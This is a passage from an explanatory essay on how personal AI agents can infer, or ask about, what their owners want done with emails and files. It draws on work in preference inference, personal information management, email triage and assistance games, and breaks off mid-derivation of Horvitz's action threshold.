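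Some of the gap between words and deeds may come from how researchers ask people what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people who had described what they wanted in an interview preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29%. People who had set their preferences through a structured manual process were almost evenly split, at 33% and 28%. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with poor sources. The participants blamed the ranking, which they thought put engagement before quality. The study can't show how common the gap is, because it excluded people who didn't have one.

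### The planner and the reward

These studies show that what people do can differ from what they say they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove more generally that even an observer who knew everything a person would ever do could not work out what she wants without assuming something about how she makes decisions.

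They describe a person with two functions. The reward function, R, gives each action a in each situation s a score from −1 to 1, according to how much she wants it. The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all her good sense, biases and habits. Her behaviour is a policy, π, which gives the action she takes in each situation. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour if

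p(R) = π.

The observer sees only π and has to find both p and R. This is like being asked which two numbers add up to ten. In fact any reward function will fit, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces π regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any behaviour at all:

1. (p_π, 0). The person wants nothing, so every action scores 0, and the planner p_π produces π whatever the scores are.
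2. (p_g, R_π). The person wants exactly what she does. R_π(s, a) is 1 if a = π(s) and 0 otherwise, and the "greedy" planner p_g takes the action with the highest score, so p_g(R)(s) = argmax_a R(s, a).
3. (−p_g, −R_π). The person wants the opposite of what she does and always gets it wrong. A minus sign in front of a planner means that it reverses the scores before using them, so −p(R) = p(−R). The two reversals cancel out: −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

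All three are absurd as accounts of a human being, so it is natural to look for a simpler explanation. Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the same data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing.

Unfortunately the absurd pairs are very simple. Take any pair (p, R) that fits, including the true one. A program that describes it needs only a little more code to apply p to R, which gives π. It then needs only a little more to build any of the three pairs out of π. If c is the length of the extra code, then

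K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

and the same holds for the other two. So no explanation of her behaviour, however clever, can be simpler than the absurd ones by more than c. Reversing the signs also takes very little code, so if (p, R) is the truth, (−p, −R) fits the same behaviour and is about equally simple. Occam's razor can't even tell an observer whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

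Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person is much more complex than the absurd ones, but this part is a conjecture. A realistic account would need a lot of detail about the person's biases, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The part they prove has a gap too, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by assuming a "reasonable" language, in which the extra code is short.

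Collecting more data about a person's behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because the proof already assumes the observer knows the whole of π, including what the person would do in situations she will never be in. An agent with forty years of her email knows far less.

### An unread letter

Suppose a man opens a shop's email every day but hasn't opened a long letter his mother sent as an attachment six weeks ago. He now types "clear out my inbox". His policy so far is π(shop) = open and π(letter) = leave. In each explanation below, leaving a message unopened scores 0.

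| Explanation | Reward for opening | Planner | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| He likes the shop and wants nothing from his mother | Shop 1, letter −1 | Takes the action with the highest score | Keep the shop's emails and delete the letter |
| He wants to read the letter but dreads it, and opens the shop's emails out of boredom | Shop −0.2, letter 1 | Adds 0.5 to opening the shop's email for its pull and takes 1.2 off opening the letter for the dread, then takes the action with the highest score | Keep the letter and unsubscribe from the shop |
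| He acts out of habit and doesn't care about either | Shop 0, letter 0 | Opens whatever he usually opens, whatever the scores | Delete both |

In the second explanation, opening the shop's email comes to −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so he opens it. Opening the letter comes to 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so he leaves it. All three explanations predict that tomorrow he will open the shop's email and not the letter. If he carries on as before for another six weeks, the agent will be no closer to knowing which explanation is right.

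Most people would take the dread seriously and think pure habit unlikely. Those who knew about a family quarrel might favour the first explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann don't deny that people make such judgements and often agree. They attribute this to shared "normative assumptions" about what others tend to want and what mistakes they tend to make, which didn't come from the man's behaviour.

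Personal agents built on language models have a way round the proof, because they begin with assumptions that the observer in the proof lacks. The models learned these from a great deal of writing in which people explain themselves and each other, including many accounts of putting off a painful letter. But the assumptions may be wrong for this man. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which judgements about what is rational varied between cultures and between people in the same culture, and in which people's opinions of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

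Some evidence suggests that general knowledge of people isn't enough for current models to infer what a particular person prefers. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues had models plan simulated household tasks, such as putting food away, for users with particular preferences. They counted the corrections each plan needed, meaning steps added, removed or changed. When they told GPT-5.5 the preference, its plans for one group of tasks needed 0.14 corrections on average. When it had to infer the preference from three examples of the user's behaviour, they needed 6.07, or 2.41 if it first put the preference into words. Each set of examples contained more than one pattern, so the model had to decide which mattered. The tests didn't include users who were avoiding something they wanted to do, as the man with the letter may be.

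### Models of biased choosers

If behaviour fits too many explanations, one remedy is to allow only planners that make the kinds of mistake people make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) had already built a program that does this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. In its model, people can have false beliefs, and they can be inconsistent over time because they give too much weight to the present.

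The standard formula for the second kind of mistake is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures how impatient the person is. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55 today, so the person takes $100 now instead. But $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23 and $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44, so he plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, he changes his mind and takes the $100.

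The formula can explain the unread letter. Suppose that reading it would cause the man 6 units of distress at once and bring him 10 units of relief the next day. He would be 4 units better off. But reading it today feels like −6 + 10/2 = −1, so he leaves it. Reading it tomorrow feels like −6/2 + 10/3 = 0.33, so he decides to read it then. The next day he does the same sum and gets −1 again. He can go on like this for six weeks, intending each evening to read the letter the next day.

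Evans and colleagues call someone like this "naive", because he doesn't foresee that he will change his mind. A "sophisticated" person is just as impatient but knows it. He would realise that he won't read the letter tomorrow either, and might ask his sister to read it to him over the phone.

To infer what someone wants, the program considers many possible people. They differ in what they value and believe, how impatient they are, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how often they act at random. In symbols, where θ stands for one such person,

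P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

The program favours people who were plausible to begin with and who would probably have acted as the real person did.

In one test, someone walked through a small simulated town to get lunch, twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. The program inferred, with a probability of 59%, that he preferred the café, because he had taken a longer route to it, avoiding a doughnut shop. A version that didn't allow for inconsistency inferred that he preferred doughnuts, and could only account for the café trip as a random error.

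An inbox may contain similar clues. If the man has "snoozed" his mother's letter every evening, so that it returns to the top of his inbox the next day, he probably means to read it. Someone who wanted nothing from his mother would have little reason to snooze it. An agent that knows how procrastinators behave can use the snoozes to choose between two of the explanations in the table, even though the man has never opened the letter.

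The evidence that the program gets preferences right is thin. A probability of 59% is not much better than a coin toss, and the walker was fictional, so nobody could ask him what he preferred. Evans and colleagues instead compared the program with 50 people who saw the same three walks, and 54% of them thought he preferred the café. They acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than other people's guesses.

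False beliefs make the problem harder because they add possible explanations for the same behaviour. In another test, some people suggested that the walker had been heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. Similarly, the man may never have seen his mother's letter, because his mail service put it in the spam folder. In that case the agent only has to tell him it is there.

### When the model of error is wrong

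Many programs that infer preferences assume that people choose what they want, apart from random slips. Evans and colleagues warn that if a bias repeatedly stops someone from choosing what he wants, such a program may conclude that he doesn't want it. Their example is a person who smokes every day but wishes he could quit.

Suppose an agent begins with even odds that the man wants to read his mother's letter. It assumes that he would have a 50% chance of opening it on any given day if he wanted to read it, and would never open it if he didn't. After 42 days with the letter unopened, the agent's odds are more than four trillion to one that he doesn't want to read it. But if he is a procrastinator of the kind described above, he would have left it unopened all that time even if he wanted to read it, so the odds should still be even. With the wrong model of his mistakes, the agent grows more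 certain with each extra day of records without learning anything more about what he wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann similarly warn, citing 2017 work by Smitha Milli and others, that a model of what someone wants can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence if it is built on a false assumption.

Kleinberg and colleagues' later work gives a way to estimate the cost of one such assumption. A platform that maximises engagement for its users' sake is in effect assuming that the impulsive self doesn't exist. In the example with the table, this mistake cost the user her entire benefit of 10. But they also prove that the mistake is sometimes cheap. If no content has a moreishness above α, and the value of all content is within β of some figure v₀, the user loses at most

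2β × T + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α),

where T is the number of items she would view if the platform chose what was best for her. With v₀ = 3, β = 0 and α = 0.1, she loses at most 0.33 out of 10. With α = 0.9 the limit is 27, which is no protection.

So where temptation is weak, as with parcel notices and train tickets, an agent can probably assume that behaviour reflects what a person values. It should be more careful with anything a company has designed to be hard to resist. The theorem doesn't cover things people avoid because they dread them, and an inbox may contain a lot of those.

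Correcting for biases can also go wrong. An agent that expects procrastination might remind the man about the letter every evening, even though he has cut off contact with his mother for good reasons. An agent that expects temptation might unsubscribe someone from a wine merchant whose emails he enjoys and doesn't regret. Evans and colleagues reduce this risk by assigning probabilities to several explanations, but that helps only if the right one is among them.

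Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use surveys to find out what kind of content they have. Under some conditions in their model, longer visits always go with a lower benefit to the user. A platform could ask a small number of users how they felt about a visit, and check whether longer visits left them more or less satisfied. It could keep using its behavioural data where satisfaction rises with visit length, and rely on that data less elsewhere. The owner of an inbox could similarly tell the agent, for a handful of emails, whether she was glad she had opened them.

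## The view that the worth of a message or file is personal

In *The User-Subjective Approach to Personal Information Management Systems*, Bergman, Beyth-Marom and Nachmias argue that importance doesn't lie in the information itself, because what is priceless to one person can be worthless to another. In their example, one person might file a bookmark for a website about the Roquefort caves under "Trip to France", another under "Geology Course" and a third under "Food". The traveller may have no use for the bookmark once the holiday is over, while the geology student needs it until the exam.

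People who hold this view object to agents that judge an item by its surface category or by what it would be worth to most people. They can still agree that behaviour is evidence, though sometimes misleading evidence, of what people want. If they are right, the labels that a system reads off an item should poorly predict whether the owner wants it, and the owner's history with the item should predict this better.

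### Piles, inboxes and reminders

Much of the evidence comes from researchers who asked people to explain how they organize their papers. In 1983 Thomas Malone published a study of how office workers arranged their desks, based on interviews with ten of them. People piled up papers partly because deciding where to file them was hard, and partly because seeing them was a reminder to do something. A letter that has sat on a desk for a month may look abandoned even though its owner left it there on purpose.

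Whittaker and Sidner (1996), in *Email Overload*, found the same habit in email. They interviewed 20 office workers at Lotus, a software company, and measured the mailboxes of 18. The average inbox held 2,482 messages, and people had filed only 858 elsewhere. If they had dealt with each message once and then filed or deleted it, their inboxes would have held only a few unread messages. They left messages in the inbox because they still had to act on them, hadn't finished reading them, were in the middle of a conversation, or didn't yet know whether they mattered.

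The last of these reasons is a problem for any agent that judges messages as they arrive. Whittaker and Sidner point out that a message's value may depend on later events. Many more emails on the same subject may follow and show that it was important, or nothing more may come of it. One woman who had just started a job kept emails about servers and infrastructure that she couldn't understand, and later needed them for a presentation. Neither she nor an agent could have worked this out from the emails on the day they came.

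Moving a message can do harm even if nobody deletes it. Five of the 20 workers had tried keeping unfinished business in a "to do" folder, and four of them gave up because they had to remember to look there. The fifth had set up her screen so that the folder appeared right above her new mail. If an agent archived such messages, its owner might miss a deadline.

The same message can also mean different things in different people's inboxes. Whittaker and Sidner's "frequent filers" cleared their inboxes every day and kept about 43 messages in them, so anything still there was probably a task. Their "no filers" kept about 3,100, more than half of them over three months old, and relied on search. An old message is good evidence that a frequent filer still needs it, but it is hardly evidence of anything in a no filer's inbox. An agent has to know how its owner uses an inbox before it can infer much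 from the contents.

People may not fall into such neat groups. In *Revisiting Whittaker & Sidner's "Email Overload" Ten Years Later*, Fisher, Brush and colleagues (2006) examined 600 mailboxes at a high-tech company and found little evidence of distinct strategies for managing email. Most people were somewhere in between. Inboxes were about the same size as in 1996, but archives had grown tenfold.

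### What people say about their old files

People sometimes misjudge what their own files are worth to them. For *The Long Term Fate of Our Digital Belongings*, Marshall, Bly and Brun-Cottan (2007) interviewed twelve experienced computer users at home. One man said he probably wouldn't be that badly off if he "blasted" his 11,230 emails away. When the researchers went through some of the older ones with him, it became clear that he had kept a few on purpose because they reminded him of people and events he would otherwise forget, and an agent that took him at his word would have deleted them.

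A student in the same study found what she thought was a CD of her presentation about birds. She said she had spent so much time on the presentation that she never wanted to throw it away. When it turned out to be a different CD, she said she didn't really need the presentation any more and that losing it didn't bother her much.

Marshall (2008), in *Rethinking Personal Digital Archiving, Part 1*, draws on five studies to explain remarks like these. People expect to lose files, and to call a file valuable is to admit how little control they have over that. They are more likely to show that they value something by copying it. Marshall and colleagues suggest that software could estimate a file's worth from five things:

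- how often the owner has copied it
- how much creative effort went into it
- how much time it took to make
- how hard it would be to replace
- its emotional impact, which the software might infer from whom the owner shared it with

This applies revealed preference to individual files. If the owner has copied the scans of the grandmother's letters to two other disks and emailed them to her sister, and the originals are gone, the scans do well on at least three of the five measures. Judging them only by when someone last opened them would make them seem worthless.

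A file's worth can change even when nobody touches it, so its history can't fully reveal what it is worth. Marshall gives the example of a casual photo that becomes precious when the person in it dies. If that person instead starts a painful divorce, the owner may want the photo gone. The photo and its history are the same in both cases, so an agent would need to know what had happened to the people. Interviews with a dozen people can show that such cases exist, but not what share of the files on a typical disk they make up.

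### Importance as a relation

Bergman, Beyth-Marom and Nachmias think that a file is important only in relation to a person, much as a ring is an heirloom only in relation to a family, so examining the file alone can't reveal its importance. Their "user-subjective approach" starts from the fact that the person who stores an item is also the one who will look for it. Software for one person's files can therefore use attributes that make sense only to that person, whereas a library has to catalogue books for strangers and so relies on attributes like author, title and topic.

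They name three of these attributes. The first is the subject the owner connects an item with, which the software should use to group related items, such as the emails, files and bookmarks for a chemistry course. The second is the item's importance to the owner compared with other items, which should determine how prominently the software displays the item. The third is the context in which the owner last used the item, which the software should restore when she returns to the item.

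Supporters of this view cite a 1991 study by Barbara Kwasnik, who asked eight academics to describe how they organised the documents in their offices. Of the attributes they mentioned, 30% were about the document itself, such as its author or form, and 70% were about their own dealings with it, such as the situation they used it in. The sample is small and unusual, but if the proportions are anywhere near typical, an agent that reads only the document misses most of what its owner considers when organising it.

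People also find it hard to act on their own judgements of importance. In *It's Not That Important*, Bergman, Tucker and colleagues (2009) explain this with prospect theory, an account of how people make risky decisions. Keeping a file is the default, people give too much weight to the small chance that they will need it, and losing it would hurt more than a tidier folder would please them. The paper cites an earlier study in which people spent hours sorting their paper archives for an office move but discarded only 22%.

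Their remedy is a third option, "demotion", which makes an item less visible without removing it. Their prototype, GrayArea, adds a grey strip to the bottom of each folder. The owner drags unimportant files into the strip, where they no longer distract her but are still in the folder where she would look for them. Ninety-six people each cleaned up two of their own folders, with and without the strip. The strip reduced clutter by 13%, and 81% of participants found demoting files easier than deleting them. In an earlier survey of 84 computer users, 79% had already moved unimportant files out of the way, for example to an archive folder or a CD.

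Demotion would help an agent even more than it helps a person, because it makes mistakes less harmful. By Gumbo's rule, an agent had to be 98% sure before deleting a file if losing a wanted one was 98 times as bad as keeping an unwanted one. If the owner can find a wrongly demoted file in its usual folder, the mistake might be only twice as bad, and the agent would need to be 50% sure. But the abandoned "to do" folders suggest that some of these mistakes would still matter, since a message that is out of sight no longer reminds anyone.

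### Old files in the cloud

In 2018 Mohammad Taha Khan and colleagues showed 100 users of Dropbox or Google Drive ten files each from their own accounts and asked what they wanted done with them. The users had forgotten that half of the files were there, and 83% of the users wanted to delete at least one.

An agent should not assume it may delete something because its owner has forgotten it. Marshall describes how people look through a cardboard box of personal treasures and find things they had completely forgotten. Nobody would think to search for such a thing, but it can bring back a memory as soon as its owner sees it.

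In 2021 Khan and colleagues tried to predict whether people would want to keep, delete or protect their files. They first interviewed 17 people about what makes a file useful, sensitive, or worth deleting or protecting. Then 108 long-term users labelled 3,525 files from their own accounts. The researchers used these labels to train a program called Aletheia, which uses a file's contents and details such as its type and dates. It predicted the owner's choice with 79% accuracy.

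That is evidence against the view that an agent can learn nothing from a file's features about its worth to a particular owner. But the way Aletheia reached that figure supports a milder version of the view. It did ten percentage points better when it first predicted how useful and how sensitive the owner would find the file, and used those predictions to decide what the owner would want done. An accuracy of 79% would be enough to draw up a list for the owner to check, but it is too low for an agent to delete files unsupervised, since about one decision in five would be wrong.

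### How Gmail ranks messages

Mail services make predictions like this for enormous numbers of people. In 2010 Google introduced Priority Inbox, which ranks a Gmail user's messages and puts the ones it expects to matter in a section of their own. Three of its engineers, Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, explained the method in a paper that year. Each message has a set of features, f, such as how much of the sender's mail the user reads and whether the user started the conversation. Every feature has a weight g that all users share and a weight w that belongs to one user. The system adds them up and turns the total into a probability:

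s = Σ f_i g_i + Σ f_i w_i

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)).

Suppose the shared weights give a school newsletter a total of −2, which means a 12% chance of being important to a new user. If a mother opens every issue, her own weights might add 3, raising the total to 1 and the chance to 73%. Her neighbour, whose children left the school years ago, stays at 12%. The system can make a reasonable guess from the shared weights on a user's first day, then correct it with personal weights as evidence comes in.

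Learning these weights requires data on which past messages were important, but users rarely label them. The system therefore counts a message as important if the user acted on it within a certain time of its arrival, for example by opening it, replying to it or marking it as important. The engineers reported an accuracy of about 80% by that standard.

Priority Inbox is therefore personal only in that it learns a different pattern for each user. It defines important messages the same way for everyone, as those the user will soon act on. By that definition, the mother's unread letter is unimportant, and the shop's emails that her son opens every day are important. The emails about servers would probably have counted as unimportant too, because their value became clear only after the time limit for acting on them had passed.

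Some recent work doesn't consult the recipient. Ray, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Argo*, describe a system that labels company email by priority, urgency and whether it needs a reply. They tested it partly on messages from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They treated the labels given by the language model GPT-4.1 as the correct answers, and the new system matched them closely at less than a hundredth of the cost. This is a sensible way to compare costs, but it can't show whether the managers who received those emails would have agreed with GPT-4.1 about which ones deserved an answer.

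### One inbox, checked by its owner

In *Measure Before You Train*, Lucca (2026) compared an agent's email labels with the recipient's own judgement. The agent, Foyer, was in daily use on one person's Italian and English email, and it stored a type for every message, such as "request", "update" or "newsletter". Nobody had checked these labels until October 2026, when the owner decided the right type for each of 231 sampled emails. Foyer's labels were right for 28% of them, while labelling every email an update would have been right for 57%.

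The labels were bad for ordinary reasons. Many came from a keyword rule that labelled a message an offer if the word "price" appeared in its subject or opening lines, and others came from an earlier language model. The list of message types also included "client", which describes the sender rather than the message. Lucca later made the sender's relationship to the owner a separate question, which automatically made 32 of the stored labels wrong. But even if all 32 had counted as right, the score would have been only 42%.

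The 28% also reflects how Lucca chose the emails, so it is not Foyer's accuracy in daily use. The sample drew on all of Foyer's stored types and contained a larger share of rare ones than the inbox does. When Lucca adjusted for this, the score dropped to 13%.

A very simple program did much better. It counted words and pairs of words, learned from the owner's labels, and got the type right for 79% of the emails it hadn't learned from. The best language model, which had seen none of the owner's labels, scored 74%, and the difference may be due to chance.

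Lucca also asked two outsiders to label 60 of the emails, showing them only the sender, subject, date and text. The table gives their agreement with the owner as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Question about the email | First outsider | Second outsider |
|---|---|---|
| What type of message is it? | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Is it noise? | 0.67 | 0.37 |
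| How urgent is it? | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Does it need action within 48 hours? | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Does it need a reply? | 0.15 | 0.05 |

A stranger can tell what type of message an email is nearly as well as its owner can. On whether it needs a reply, the outsiders agreed with the owner hardly more than chance would predict. The owner thought that 18 of the 60 did, and each outsider picked only five. Lucca concludes that the answer depends more on the owner's own threshold for what deserves a reply than on anything in the text. The outsiders may also have lacked facts, such as a promise the owner had made over the phone. In either case, a better reading of the email would not have supplied the answer. (With so few emails, the kappas in the last two rows are very uncertain.)

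This casts some doubt on systems that learn "needs a reply" from GPT-4.1's labels, as Argo does. Part of the simple program's advantage was that it had learned the owner's own conventions. When Lucca scored it against the outsiders' answers, it lost its lead on every question except type, where it hadn't been ahead on these 60 emails.

### The price of a missed email

The most accurate system was not always the safest. Lucca worked out what each system would have done with the emails, and counted how often it ignored one that needed a reply or a task. There were 68 of these. The simple program ignored 12, and a language model called Gemma 4 26B ignored three but created far more useless tasks. Which of them is better depends on how bad it is to miss an email. Lucca gives the total cost as

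L = c × m + t + 0.5 × d + n,

where m is the number of missed emails, t the number of useless tasks, d the number of useless drafts and n the number of noise emails left in the inbox. The price of a missed email, c, is up to the owner. The simple program's cost comes to 12c + 9.5 and Gemma's to 3c + 69.5.

| Price of a missed email (c) | Simple program | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.5 | 75.5 |
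| 5 | 69.5 | 84.5 |
| 10 | 129.5 | 99.5 |
| 20 | 249.5 | 129.5 |

The two do equally well when c is about 6.7. A freelancer who could lose a month's work by missing one message would want Gemma, while someone who mostly gets newsletters would want the simple program. So two people who received the same emails and agreed about every one might still need different agents. With only 231 emails, the differences between the leading systems could be due to chance, but the dependence on c doesn't come from the sample.

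A study of one inbox can show that an agent's labels may be worse than a constant guess without anyone noticing, but not how often this happens. The owner's judgement was also not entirely independent, because models had suggested answers first. In the first round, the owner kept 110 of the 115 types they proposed. Lucca also left out eight messages, some because they were empty and others because they were private family mail. On the personal view, labels should do worst on family mail, so the study may understate the problem.

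### Where plain features are enough

Something can be personal and still easy to predict. The same accountant may be one person's supplier and another person's sister, and the text of an email often doesn't reveal which. The best language model that Lucca tried inferred the sender's relationship to the owner correctly 60% of the time. For the 63% of emails whose sender appeared elsewhere in the sample, looking up how the owner had labelled other emails from the same address gave the right answer 98.6% of the time. Guessing the most common relationship for the rest brought overall accuracy to 86%. An agent therefore usually needs to learn a sender's relationship to the owner only once.

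The time the owner last opened something is also a useful clue, and many people are content to rely on it. Before building GrayArea, its designers showed students three designs on paper. One listed files automatically by when the owner last opened them, and in the other two the owner marked unimportant files by hand. Of the 70 students who chose a favourite, 20 picked the automatic list, 18 GrayArea, and 21 the design that faded unimportant files to grey. The other 11 preferred what they already had. The automatic list should have done worse if people thought that only they could judge what mattered.

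Recency works well for what someone is busy with, such as the slides for tomorrow's talk, but badly for things they keep for a rare occasion or for their own sake, such as a will or scanned letters. Deleting one of these by mistake may be permanent. An agent can reduce the danger by checking whether it could get the item back. Participants in Marshall's studies worried much less about music they could buy again than about their own photos and documents. An agent probably needs only the surface category to judge an old installer that is still on the maker's website.

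Plain features are least useful when an item's worth depends on a plan, a memory or an obligation that the records don't mention. Sometimes the owner can supply the missing information in a few words. In another of Lucca's tests, systems had to assign 352 emails to the owner's projects. Given only the projects' names, a model called Nimble v4-max got 28% right. When the owner added one line about each project, it got 68%, not far below the 76% of the simple program trained on the owner's past labels.

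An owner's instructions can also go wrong. Sreedhar, Kaul and Chilton (2026), in *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems*, gave eight people an email assistant that let them create their own categories and features by describing them. Over three days they adapted the inbox to their work, but some of what they asked for didn't work as they intended, or filtered out mail they hadn't meant to exclude, so they had to keep checking it. For example, someone who tells an agent to hide messages from recruiters may not be thinking of an old friend who is now a recruiter.

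## The view that the agent should ask

The owner of the grandmother's scanned letters could tell an agent in a few seconds whether the originals are safe. People who think the agent should ask can point to many cases like this, where a person knows something that isn't in the records. They also argue more generally that some preferences don't exist until someone asks about them, that an agent unsure of its user's aims does better by deferring, and that people object even to some correct inferences.

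### Preferences that people construct

In a 1973 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered bets to players at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. One was a fairly safe bet, with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other was a long shot, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when players named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. An observer would draw opposite conclusions about which bet these players preferred, depending on whether the observer saw only their choices or only their prices.

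*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews the research that followed. One explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds. When they choose between bets, they pay more attention to the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They designed an experiment around thirteen possible objections, including that psychologists had run the earlier studies, but the reversals persisted.

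Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference when they have to express one, instead of reading it off a "master list". Lichtenstein and Slovic, in a later book also called *The Construction of Preference*, add that people use whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. So a woman who has never considered what should happen to her late father's emails may not have a preference about them yet. If she doesn't, an agent can't find one in her records, however well it reads them, and has to ask her to choose.

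This argument applies to only some decisions. Slovic applies it to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs and surgical treatments. He also reports that the reversals finally disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone who has cleared out her newsletters every Friday for ten years has had plenty of repetition, so her preferences about them are probably stable enough to infer.

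### Why an unsure agent gains by deferring

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same reward, but it depends on a number, θ, that only the person knows. The robot can do well only by finding out what she wants, so it has a reason to ask and she has a reason to teach it.

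"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses an example about office supplies to show why watching someone isn't enough. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, estimates it as 0.25, the average of that range, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

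People usually don't write or ignore emails to show a future agent what they care about. When the agent asks a question, though, the owner can answer in a way meant to teach it what she values.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, put a value on deferring. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but it is unsure what U is. It can act, do nothing, or propose the action and wait for her answer. If she always approves when U is positive and refuses when it is negative, the three options are worth

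E[U], 0 and E[max(U, 0)],

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The last is never less than the other two. It is greater than both whenever the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative.

Suppose deleting an old email gains 1 if the owner doesn't want it and loses 200 if she does, and the agent is 95% sure that she doesn't. Deleting it immediately has an expected value of 0.95 − 10 = −9.05. Proposing to delete it and waiting for her answer has an expected value of 0.95, because she will refuse if she wants the email. This assumes that she answers correctly and that answering takes her no time or effort.

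The agent also has to estimate its own uncertainty accurately. *The Off-Switch Game* shows that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty makes it more willing to defer but less useful. An agent that was unsure about everything would ask the person even about routine emails, such as parcel notices.

Current models may tend not to ask. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, discourages clarifying questions because it aims for single responses that people rate highly. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for clarification less often when they did more reasoning.

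### Inferences that are right but unwelcome

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them from their chat histories. They adapted Shaikh and colleagues' general user model and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Participants picked one inference from each of six categories, such as relationships and goals. The system then added the most sensitive of the remaining inferences in each category. Participants rated the resulting 215 inferences for accuracy, usefulness, comfort and other qualities on five-point scales.

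Participants rated 77% of the inferences accurate and were mostly comfortable with them, at 4.0 out of 5 on average. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Some of these inferences were wrong. For example, the system treated a detail from a pasted job description as a fact about the person who had pasted it. Fifteen inferences were accurate but still uncomfortable, and participants described subjects including gender identity and unpublished research. Participants also saw little use in the system knowing 23 of the 166 things it had inferred accurately.

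People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that also surprised them. Comfort averaged 1.74 for these, compared with 3.17 for inferences that were intrusive but not surprising. An agent could reduce the surprise by asking before it acts on an inference, but a careless question could also cause surprise. An agent that asks "Shall I hide the emails about your divorce?" reveals that it has worked out that the owner is getting divorced. It could avoid revealing this by asking "Are there any people whose emails I should leave alone?" instead.

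Participants were also more comfortable with some uses of an inference than others. They rated their comfort at 3.75 for ChatGPT's provider using it to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers using it, and 2.34 for outside tools using it to take actions for them. Some wanted to approve each action. One said of such tools, "I would want to validate at least initially."

This study is only weak evidence about personal agents. About half the participants found the idea of tools that take actions too abstract to distinguish from advertising. Participants trusted ChatGPT's provider partly because they had chosen to use it, and people usually choose their personal agent too. They were also mostly young Americans who knew AI well. The study deliberately included sensitive inferences, so it can't measure how often unwelcome ones occur. It does show that people would still object to some of what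 a more accurate agent infers.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Microsoft researchers studied the choice between acting and asking in the 1990s. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a system that tried to work out when Excel users needed help. The researchers first had human experts watch users' screens from another room and type advice. The experts could often tell what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and their bad advice did more harm than expected. Users took the bad advice seriously and tried the features it mentioned, which convinced the experts that they had guessed right. An agent that learns from how people respond to its suggestions could make the same mistake.

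Their prototype offered help only when the probability that the user wanted it passed a threshold, which the user could adjust with a "volume control". Microsoft's 1997 Office Assistant left this out and made suggestions only when users asked for help.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, explains how to calculate such a threshold. His example is LookOut, an assistant that read each email a user opened in Outlook and estimated the probability, p, that she wanted to schedule something. Let A stand for acting and G for the user having that goal, with ¬ meaning "not". The calculation needs four utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is:

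| | She has the goal | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts | u(A, G) | u(A, ¬G) |
| It does nothing | u(¬A, G) | u(¬A, ¬G) |

Acting is worth p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, ¬G) on average, and doing nothing is worth p × u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A, ¬G). The threshold is the probability at which these are equal. Collecting the terms gives

p × [u(A, G) − u(¬A, G)] = (1 − p) × [u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G)].

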